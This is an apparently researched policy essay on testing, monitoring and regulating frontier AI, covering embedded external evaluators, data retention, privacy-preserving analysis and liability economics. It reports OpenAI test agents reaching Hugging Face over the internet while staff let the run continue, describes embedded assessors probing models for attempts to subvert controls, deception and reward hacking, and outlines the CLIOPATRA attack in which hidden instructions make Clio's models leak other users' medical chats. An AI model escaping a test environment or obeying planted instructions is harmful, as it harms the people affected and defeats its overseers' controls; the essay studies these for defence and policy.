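The five gates in Heron's story did not include a check on whether the tests themselves were safe to run. OpenAI now has one for some tests. After the incident, it kept ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cyber tests to resume. A model can restart only for a particular kind of work, with restrictions on its environment and network access, and with monitoring and review.

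This makes testing before release less distinct from monitoring in use. A release test provides the evidence for deciding whether to release a model, but running the test can expose outsiders to the model, so the test itself needs to be approved beforehand and monitored while it runs.

Outsiders still depend heavily on the company to tell them what it has found. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack a day after discovering it. But an internal team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and the public didn't learn of that until 26 August. The company has since set deadlines for disclosing incidents, but these are voluntary.

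### Letting outsiders work inside the company

A test of a finished model could not have revealed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its evaluations, or that staff would let a suspicious run continue. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues partly on these grounds that outside evaluators need to work inside companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo's other reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

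METR had already tried an approach that did not depend on release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared information about how they monitored AI in-house. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise so it could be repeated periodically. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

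In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, each with a different task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether any have happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them.

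*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of the terms for METR and Goodfire. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

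According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.

### Are the assessors independent enough?

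Critics object most strongly to the limits on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, a fired OpenAI employee who was its technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, accuses the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

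OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and the company says it is sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The Hugging Face incident gives the critics a good reason to care about employees' conversations and messages. One team saw agents on the internet in May, and on-call staff learned of the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance. An assessor who read only model transcripts could discover what the agents had done, but might not learn which employees knew about it or why they let the test continue.

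OpenAI also has some control over who investigates it, since it must approve Transluce's staff in advance and can reject their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. Goodfire's role raises a different concern because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but welcomes the extra help.

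The rules on publication are meant to protect both OpenAI's secrets and Apollo's freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

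Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication could help an attacker, but there is less reason to delay publishing a finding about the company's conduct, such as an ignored alert.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found a problem in a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

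## What does monitoring cost in privacy, and which uses can it not see?

Transluce's staff will read transcripts from OpenAI's own training and tests, but monitoring a public service means processing customers' conversations, which can contain diagnoses, contracts and unpublished code. Keeping more of these conversations helps a company find misuse, but it also leaves more for someone to steal, misread or demand in court.

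### Why monitors need a history

A filter that blocks single dangerous answers could delete each exchange as soon as it has checked it, but some attacks are visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a request with small changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. A monitor can recognise this only if it has the earlier prompts and some way to tell that they belong together.

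Linking a user's requests can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one user in a million is planning a cyberattack, and that user is twice as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of technical question. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are two in a million. If each further question is independent evidence, it doubles the odds again, so ten questions bring them to about one in a thousand and twenty to about even. Real questions are rarely independent, since a network engineer may ask all twenty for honest reasons.

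The retention period limits how much of this evidence a monitor can combine. If the twenty questions arrive evenly over 60 days and the company deletes each one after 30 days, the monitor has only about ten at a time, and the odds stay near one in a thousand. The company could keep a running score for each account and delete the text. This would be less intrusive, but nobody could later check whether the score was fair.

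The same linking exposes people who have done nothing wrong. A user might ask about a lump in March, a divorce in April and a job at a named firm in May. Each conversation reveals little about who the user is, but together they could identify the person and disclose a possible illness.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The table gives the main retention periods from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the *Temporary chat FAQ* and the data rules for its API. Anthropic's come from *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*, a page on its strongest models.

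| Data | Kept for |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety |
| OpenAI API requests, by default | Up to 30 days, with similar exceptions |
| Claude chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days, with similar exceptions |
| Claude chat that the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
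| Claude chat flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and the classifiers' scores for up to 7 |
| Business requests to Anthropic's strongest models, by default | At least 30 days |

Business customers can often get stricter terms, such as zero data retention, under which a provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic withdrew this option for its Mythos-class models in June 2026, arguing that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models as a result, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

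OpenAI used the dispute to offer an alternative, described below. In September, after talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic said eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it had a similar system of its own ready. It also said that trusting established customers isn't enough, because in some of the misuse it had seen, attackers had stolen such customers' credentials and sent requests from their accounts.

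A court can also override a company's promise about how long it keeps user data. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that a 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Users who had relied on the normal deletion period could not have known that it would change.

### Removing names and counting groups

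The simplest protection is to remove identifying details before anyone analyses the conversations. OpenAI's researchers did this automatically before they replayed old chats to predict a new model's behaviour. But details that seem harmless can still point to a person. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and descriptions of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Thorough removal can also reduce safety, because an analyst who finds a serious threat may no longer know which account to suspend.

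Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), since renamed Anthropic Insights, reports on groups of conversations so that nobody has to read individual ones. If someone asks Claude to help write to a landlord about damp in a named building, a language model instructed to omit private details first summarises the request, perhaps as "help with a housing complaint". Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.

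Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

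To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final group descriptions.

A deliberate attacker can do better than that test suggests. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats among real public ones. The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker writes a chat containing those details and hidden instructions that tell Clio's models to repeat what the other chats grouped with it contain.

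If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies, so the group reaches the minimum only if the patient's chat joins it. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and nearly all of its confident answers were right. Clio's final privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the live system, because its studies use random samples and it publishes the sampling period only afterwards. If a study sampled one chat in 100, the attacker would need to plant about 4,900 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's chat would still have only a 1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers who help design a study, or people they know, could have inside information. The 65% figure therefore overstates the present danger to any one user, but the attack shows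 that a single text can defeat several layers of protection at once.

The privacy protections also limit what Clio can do for safety. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, since it reports only patterns across many conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio to find rule-breakers, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic found a network of accounts generating spam for search engines this way, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Clio cannot identify the accounts responsible with all its protections on, so when it is used to find them, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's control over its own staff.

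### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy replaces trust in a model's discretion with a limit that someone can prove. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

So the published result must be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. Practical versions often add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

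A company can achieve this for a simple count by adding random noise. If each person contributes at most one conversation and ε is 0.1, the standard method changes the count by 10 on average. That hardly matters when 5,000 people have asked about tax, but it makes one request for a nerve agent impossible to pick out.

This loss follows from the definition. Suppose an analyst has an alarm that goes off 1% of the time when nobody has asked for a nerve agent. If one person does ask, the alarm can go off at most e^0.1 times as often, or about 1.1% of the time. Better software can't improve on this, because an alarm that reliably detected one person's request would reveal that the request was in the data.

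*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. A language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system groups the conversations and releases counts using methods that add noise. The privacy guarantee holds even if the language model fails to remove private details, the weakness that the attack on Clio exploited. Such a system could still show that thousands of accounts were producing the same spam, but not which accounts they were.

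### Letting people look only after a flag

To find a single dangerous user, some system has to examine individual conversations. The usual compromise is to let software do this and restrict human access. Anthropic's rules for its strongest models bar staff from reading retained business conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read ChatGPT content for specified reasons, including investigations of abuse or security incidents, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

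This rule makes it harder to audit the software, because reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would expose people whom nobody suspects.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, restricts human access further. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys, while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy at the time.

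The system still has to process the content in readable form, so this protects customers from OpenAI's employees more than from its software. This protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company wrongly accused of planning an attack may have to disclose confidential work to clear its name, while a guilty one has no reason to share anything. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on this kind of technology by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

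Even under zero retention, OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. It can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its reviewers may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

### When should a company tell the police?

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its monitoring detected misuse related to violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for reporting, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the attack. OpenAI later loosened its criteria and said it would have reported the account under the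 new ones. It also found that the shooter had opened a second account.

The case for reporting earlier is that a ban protects the company's service more than it protects the public. A banned user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and the company may be the only one that knows about the threat. The police can combine the company's warning with information it lacks, such as earlier violence or access to guns.

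Most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. It correctly reports 8 of them to the police but also wrongly reports one in 100,000 of its other users. The police would receive about 1,000 reports about harmless people, or 125 for each real attacker reported. Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be in a mental health crisis that armed officers at the door could make worse.

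Reporting also gives governments access to private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warned in 2024 that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. A reporting rule that seems reasonable for a planned shooting in Canada could endanger a dissident in a country that treats protest as terrorism. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, or move to a model that nobody monitors.

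Tumbler Ridge shows that the old threshold could miss a real killer, but one case isn't enough to set a new one. The right threshold depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and on what happened when the company reported such people. Requiring a trained reviewer to find a specific target, plan or means of attack before the company reports a user would reduce false reports, but it would miss people who reveal only a general wish to kill.

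### What the developer can't see

A company can monitor only the use that reaches its systems, even if it has no concern for privacy. The table shows what a developer can usually check.

| Where people use the model | What the developer can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Conversations, for as long as it keeps them | Patterns that take longer to develop |
| A business with zero retention | Each request as it arrives | Patterns across requests, unless it uses a system like Private Safety Processing |
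| An application built by another firm | Requests that the application sends | Who the users are and what they do with the answers |
| Another company's cloud platform | Whatever the platform shares | Records that stay with the platform |
| An open-weight model on a rented server | Nothing | All use, although the server's owner may see some |
| A model on someone's own device | Nothing, unless the device sends reports | All use |

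Applications built by other firms can make linking difficult and misleading. If a homework app sends questions from 50,000 pupils through one account, the AI developer may mistake them for one extremely busy user. The developer could ask the app's owner for a separate code for each pupil, but only the owner could verify that the codes were accurate. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules.

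On some cloud platforms, the cloud company holds the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Amazon is the data processor when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Monitoring models that run on people's own devices would require software on those devices to scan conversations. Stein and Dunlop compare the extreme version of scanning AI chats to the strongly criticized proposals for checking WhatsApp messages on users' phones.

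Privacy choices create gaps in research even when the developer has the data. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic only from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, API requests and Codex sessions, except in a separate experiment with staff's coding tasks. For technical reasons, they excluded conversations with attached files. They note that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

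These exclusions could hide a serious error, because the researchers checked their forecasts against traffic with the same gaps. Suppose the included conversations make up 60% of use and fail 10 times in 100,000, while the excluded ones fail 100 times in 100,000. The true rate is 46 in 100,000, but both the forecast and the later check would give 10 in 100,000. A model that misreads contracts could look reliable because people usually attach contracts as files, and conversations with attached files are excluded.

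Chats excluded from research may still be monitored for safety. OpenAI does not train on a temporary chat unless the user saves it, but may keep a copy for 30 days for safety. People who choose this setting may therefore be missing from the company's estimates of how often its model fails, but they still give up some privacy.

### Why open weights put more burden on testing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor, suspend or withdraw the copies. OpenAI took about five days to replace the flattering version of ChatGPT for all its users. If it had published that version as an open-weight model, it could have released a corrected one, but each user would have had to choose to install it. Most people would probably replace a model that gave them bad advice, but someone who valued a fault, such as a willingness to help with cyberattacks, would keep the old copy.

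Tests before an open release therefore have to cover more than the model as published. A company can surround a model with classifiers and usage limits in its own service, but people who download the weights can leave these out and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Testers need to find out what the model can do without its safeguards and how much money and work it would take to remove them. They also need to leave a safety margin, since better tools could make the same weights more dangerous a year later.

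A developer can get some evidence from real use by offering the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. It could then correct faults that appear in the first few months. This would work better for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who knew the weights were coming could wait for them.

Open weights also have advantages for oversight and privacy. Outside researchers can use tests that need access to a model's internal workings, including the method Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare failures. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. But the researchers can't learn from the weights how often the model fails when other people use it, and the hospital has to do its own monitoring.

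### Who can study the data

For models that companies run themselves, data on real use exists, but few outsiders can use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of this data. Outsiders usually have to rely on what these companies publish or on public collections, which contain more casual conversations.

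In 2026 Anthropic let research teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies that it ran through Clio. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received descriptions and counts for groups of conversations but never saw a conversation. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation groups it reviewed in each study, mainly where they described ways around its safeguards.

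Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results and could not. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response. Larger groups will protect users better, but they will also hide more of the unusual behaviour that safety researchers may want to study.

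Because the outside researchers could not read the conversations, they had trouble checking Clio's answers. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Clio will report a fault even where there was none. They tried their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that the wording had skewed Clio's answers. Anthropic's staff normally refine such questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers could not do this because each new set of results needed a privacy review.

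The pilot left out business and API customers and was slow and expensive to run. Anthropic chose the outside groups, paid for the analysis and decided what data to share. The groups could ask their own questions, but they could not investigate a particular incident or verify that the company had counted everything.

Regulators often have less information than these researchers. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. Similar totals for AI use could show a regulator which industries depend on one model, without revealing what anyone typed. To investigate a severe incident, the regulator would need the original records, which the company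 may already have deleted to protect its users.

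## When is it better to hold a system back than to correct it in use?

Testing a system before release can protect the public from its faults, but it also delays the system's benefits. A simple decision model can compare the harm prevented with the benefits lost during the delay.

### What a test has to save

Testing first pays when

q · s · (H · T + R) > D · t + C

On the left, q is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, and s is the chance that the test finds the flaw if it exists. H is the harm the flaw does each day in use, and T is the number of days until someone fixes the flaw. R is irreversible harm, which remains after the fix. On the right, D is the benefit lost for each day of delay, t is the length of the test in days, and C is the cost of the test.

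Suppose an update to Heron, the hypothetical chatbot, has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a ten-day test would find such a flaw 60% of the time. In use, the flaw would do $1 million of harm a day for ten days. Each day of delay loses $200,000 in benefits, and running the test costs $800,000, so the total cost of testing is $2.8 million.

If a fix would undo or end all the harm, R is zero and the test prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $0.3 million, so it isn't worth running. If the flaw could also do $1 billion of irreversible harm, for example by helping attackers disable a hospital network, the test prevents about $30 million on average and is clearly worth running. The test breaks even when R is about $83 million.

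The other quantities can also reverse the answer, as the table shows.

| Situation | Expected harm prevented | Cost of testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irreversible harm | $0.3 million | $2.8 million | No |
| $1 billion of irreversible harm | $30.3 million | $2.8 million | Yes |
| The same, but the test finds only 1% of such flaws | $0.5 million | $2.8 million | No |
| The same, with a 60% test that takes 180 days | $30.3 million | $36.8 million | No |
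| No irreversible harm, but nobody fixes the flaw for four years | $43.8 million | $2.8 million | Yes |

The third row is a problem for supporters of testing. A possible catastrophe can justify a long delay only if the test has a reasonable chance of revealing the danger, and random sampling has almost no chance of doing so when the failure is rare enough. The last row is a problem for supporters of monitoring, because a harm that goes unnoticed for years can do as much damage as an irreversible one.

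Better monitoring reduces T, so it can replace testing for ordinary faults. If it halved the repair time in the example, a test would prevent only $0.15 million of reversible harm. With $1 billion of irreversible harm, the same improvement would barely change the value of the test. The formula understates the value of monitoring if a monitor can stop a dangerous action before it is complete, because R then depends on the monitor too.

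The model also leaves out the possibility that a test wrongly blocks a safe system. If the test blocks 10% of safe systems and each wrong block costs $20 million in lost benefits, this adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $1.9 million, to the expected cost of testing. Irreversible harm would then have to reach about $147 million, instead of $83 million, for the test to be worth its cost.

The formula's other omissions don't all favor the same choice. It assumes that a flaw found in testing is cheap to fix and that the test can't hurt anyone, which was untrue of the hacking test that led OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. It ignores the running costs of monitors and what a developer learns from early users. It also treats the benefits lost to delay as recoverable money, but if a system would have helped doctors find cancers, some patients can't wait for its release.

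Nobody knows q, the chance of a serious flaw, for a new frontier model, but this matters less when the possible harm is very large. With $1 billion at stake and the other figures unchanged, the test is worth its cost as long as q is above about 0.5%.

### Would a developer choose to run the test?

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a developer mostly considers its own when deciding whether to test or how closely to monitor. Liability law narrows this gap by making those who cause harm pay for it. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to run every worthwhile test, even if no regulator required it.

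In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four conditions that determine whether society should rely on liability after harm occurs or on safety rules set in advance. One is who knows more about the risk. A developer can inspect its model and logs, which a regulator usually can't, and that is a reason to leave the precautions to the developer and hold it liable for mistakes. The developer's advantage is smaller for dangers outside its experience, such as biological weapons, where government specialists may know more.

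Liability also works badly if the responsible company can't pay. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · a · min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, a is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The company ignores any harm beyond its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that the victims won't sue.

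Suppose Heron's developer has $150 million and expects victims to sue half the time. A disaster that costs society $1.01 billion would cost the developer only $75 million on average. The test that prevents $30.3 million of expected harm would then save the developer only $2.25 million but cost it $2.8 million, so the developer skips it. The largest AI companies could pay far more than $150 million, but the same reasoning applies to them once the possible harm exceeds their assets. Insurance may not cover the harm a developer can't pay for. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) points to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

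Shavell's third condition is the chance of a lawsuit. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) notes that AI's harms can go unnoticed or be hard to measure, and compares them to harms to public health. Someone who loses money to a scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message, let alone which one.

The remaining condition, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check safe companies too. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

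Only some of the harms from AI meet these conditions. If a chatbot gives a business the wrong price for an order, the business will probably notice, know whom to blame and be able to recover the money. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid doesn't reliably meet any of the conditions. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

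Supporters of liability reply that if victims succeed in suing only half the time, courts can double the damages. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts could also use punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risks, including catastrophes that a system might have caused but didn't. A company could then face a large bill after a small accident, while it still had the money to pay. The commentary concedes that estimating such risks is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but notes that other approaches face it too. A regulator deciding how much testing to require also needs some idea of how bad the catastrophe could be.

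### Why a minimum standard and liability can work together

Economists once tended to treat safety rules set in advance and liability for harm afterwards as alternatives. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argues that the two can complement each other, even if every victim sues and every company can pay, because companies don't know how much care a court will demand.

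Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if a court finds that it took too little care. Suppose that 30 days of testing would be best for society. The thirtieth day costs the developer $100,000 and reduces expected harm by the same amount, leaving $2 million of expected harm. The developer thinks a court might require anything from 0 to 60 days, with every length equally likely.

At 30 days, the developer has a 50% chance of being found negligent, so it counts only half of the $100,000 reduction in harm, or $50,000. An extra day of testing also lowers its chance of having to pay the remaining $2 million by one-sixtieth, which is worth about $33,000. The total benefit to the developer is about $83,000, which is less than the day costs, so the developer stops testing too early.

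If the developer were more certain of the court's standard, it might test for too long. Suppose it expected the court to require between 20 and 40 days of testing. The thirtieth day would then reduce its chance of paying by 5 percentage points, worth $100,000, on top of the same $50,000. The developer would keep testing even after another day cost society more than it was worth.

A legal minimum can correct the first problem. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) assume that once a minimum exists, companies rule out a court accepting less. In the example, a 10-day minimum leaves the developer expecting a standard between 10 and 60 days. Each possible standard above 10 days now seems more likely, and the thirtieth day becomes worth exactly $100,000, so the developer chooses 30 days.

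This is why the minimum should usually be lower than it would be without liability. A regulator who demanded the full 30 days would push the developer beyond 30. Shavell's model supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. A regulator can't tailor a rule to every company, so it sets one minimum for all of them, and the threat of lawsuits leads those that pose greater risks to do more.

Both arguments have limits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the 1990 proof needed one further mild premise. A minimum also makes matters worse if companies are already too cautious. Most importantly, the argument fails if courts treat meeting the minimum as a complete defence, because the developer in the example could then stop after ten days without fear of a lawsuit.

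Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the risk of mistaken court judgments discourages companies from entering a market or innovating, so safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity. A small AI company might prefer a clear list of required tests to the possibility that a jury will later decide which tests it should have run.

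### Release and learn, license, or keep reviewing?

OpenAI has long favoured what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and using each step to make the next one safer. In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Altman accepted that the risks are real, but said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The argument is strongest for faults that nobody has imagined. Testers are unlikely to find a fault they aren't looking for, so s is close to zero and a longer delay helps little.

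Guerreiro and colleagues model a version of this approach in which a developer first gives the system to a limited number of people. In their model, the chance of learning about its risks is

(m / κ)^α

where m is the number of early users, κ is the number needed to learn with certainty, and α, a number below one, determines how much a small trial reveals. Suppose κ is one million. If α is 0.1, a trial with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing the risks while exposing only 1% of that number. If α is 0.9, the same trial has a chance of less than 2%. The case for a small first release therefore depends heavily on whether trouble shows itself early.

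In the same model, the main objection to leaving the decision to developers is that they don't bear the full cost of harm to others and may be more optimistic about their products than everyone else. A tax on expected harm won't reliably correct this, because the regulator doesn't know what each developer believes, and a developer that expects no harm expects to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues would instead let a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial and, after a trial, between wider release and withdrawal.

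Even that policy relies on harm growing with the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation or bad advice, but much less so for help with a biological weapon, since one person among the first 10,000 could do most of the damage that a full release would allow.

That possibility is the best argument for licensing. Under a licensing regime, as Lawfare describes it, companies would need a regulator's permission before developing or deploying AI systems especially likely to pose serious national security risks. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI's potential large-scale risks seem to warrant "'hard-touch' regulation on the level of gated approvals", and that its harms are too unpredictable for liability to make companies take proper account of them.

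Unpredictability is also the main problem for a licensing authority. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system, and concludes that "an exclusive emphasis on ex ante risk prevention is insufficient". Licensing could still prevent the dangers that testers know how to look for, such as the ability to break into networks. It would give much less assurance about a chatbot's effect on lonely users after a year, and the public might mistake approval for a guarantee against both kinds of harm.

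A third approach replaces the single decision with a series of smaller ones. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn about a technology: using it more widely, which risks spreading something dangerous that can't be taken back, and waiting, which delays its benefits. Economists who study only one kind of learning can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which kind they study. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work in which risks become clearer with time, which favours delay, and work in which risks become clearer through use, which can favour faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

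Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, a regulator caps how far the technology may have spread, based on what the regulator has learned so far. For example, it might allow 10,000 users in the first month and 100,000 in the second if no serious problem had appeared. A company that knew of a danger could expand more slowly than the cap allows. Restraint has what they call the "option value of halting tomorrow", because people who have not yet scaled a technology up can still decide not to.

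They prove that, in their model, no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. When there are finitely many possible scales, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials) whose limits change as the regulator becomes more or less confident about safety.

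These proofs assume that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly. For AI, it isn't clear what to measure. One agent with administrator access to a bank's computers may be more dangerous than a million chatbot conversations, and publishing a model's weights takes its possible scale from nothing to almost unlimited in one step.

Continuous review can also leave useful investments permanently in doubt. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects people learn only by undertaking them. They show that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen a decision. A hospital that has rebuilt its records system around an AI model may lose more from a sudden withdrawal than from a modest fault, but that is a poor reason to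 tolerate a severe fault.

### What medicines show about strict gates

Medicines are a useful test of these arguments because they have faced strict checks before sale for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally asks for at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) puts the average time from the first pre-clinical tests to approval at 12 years.

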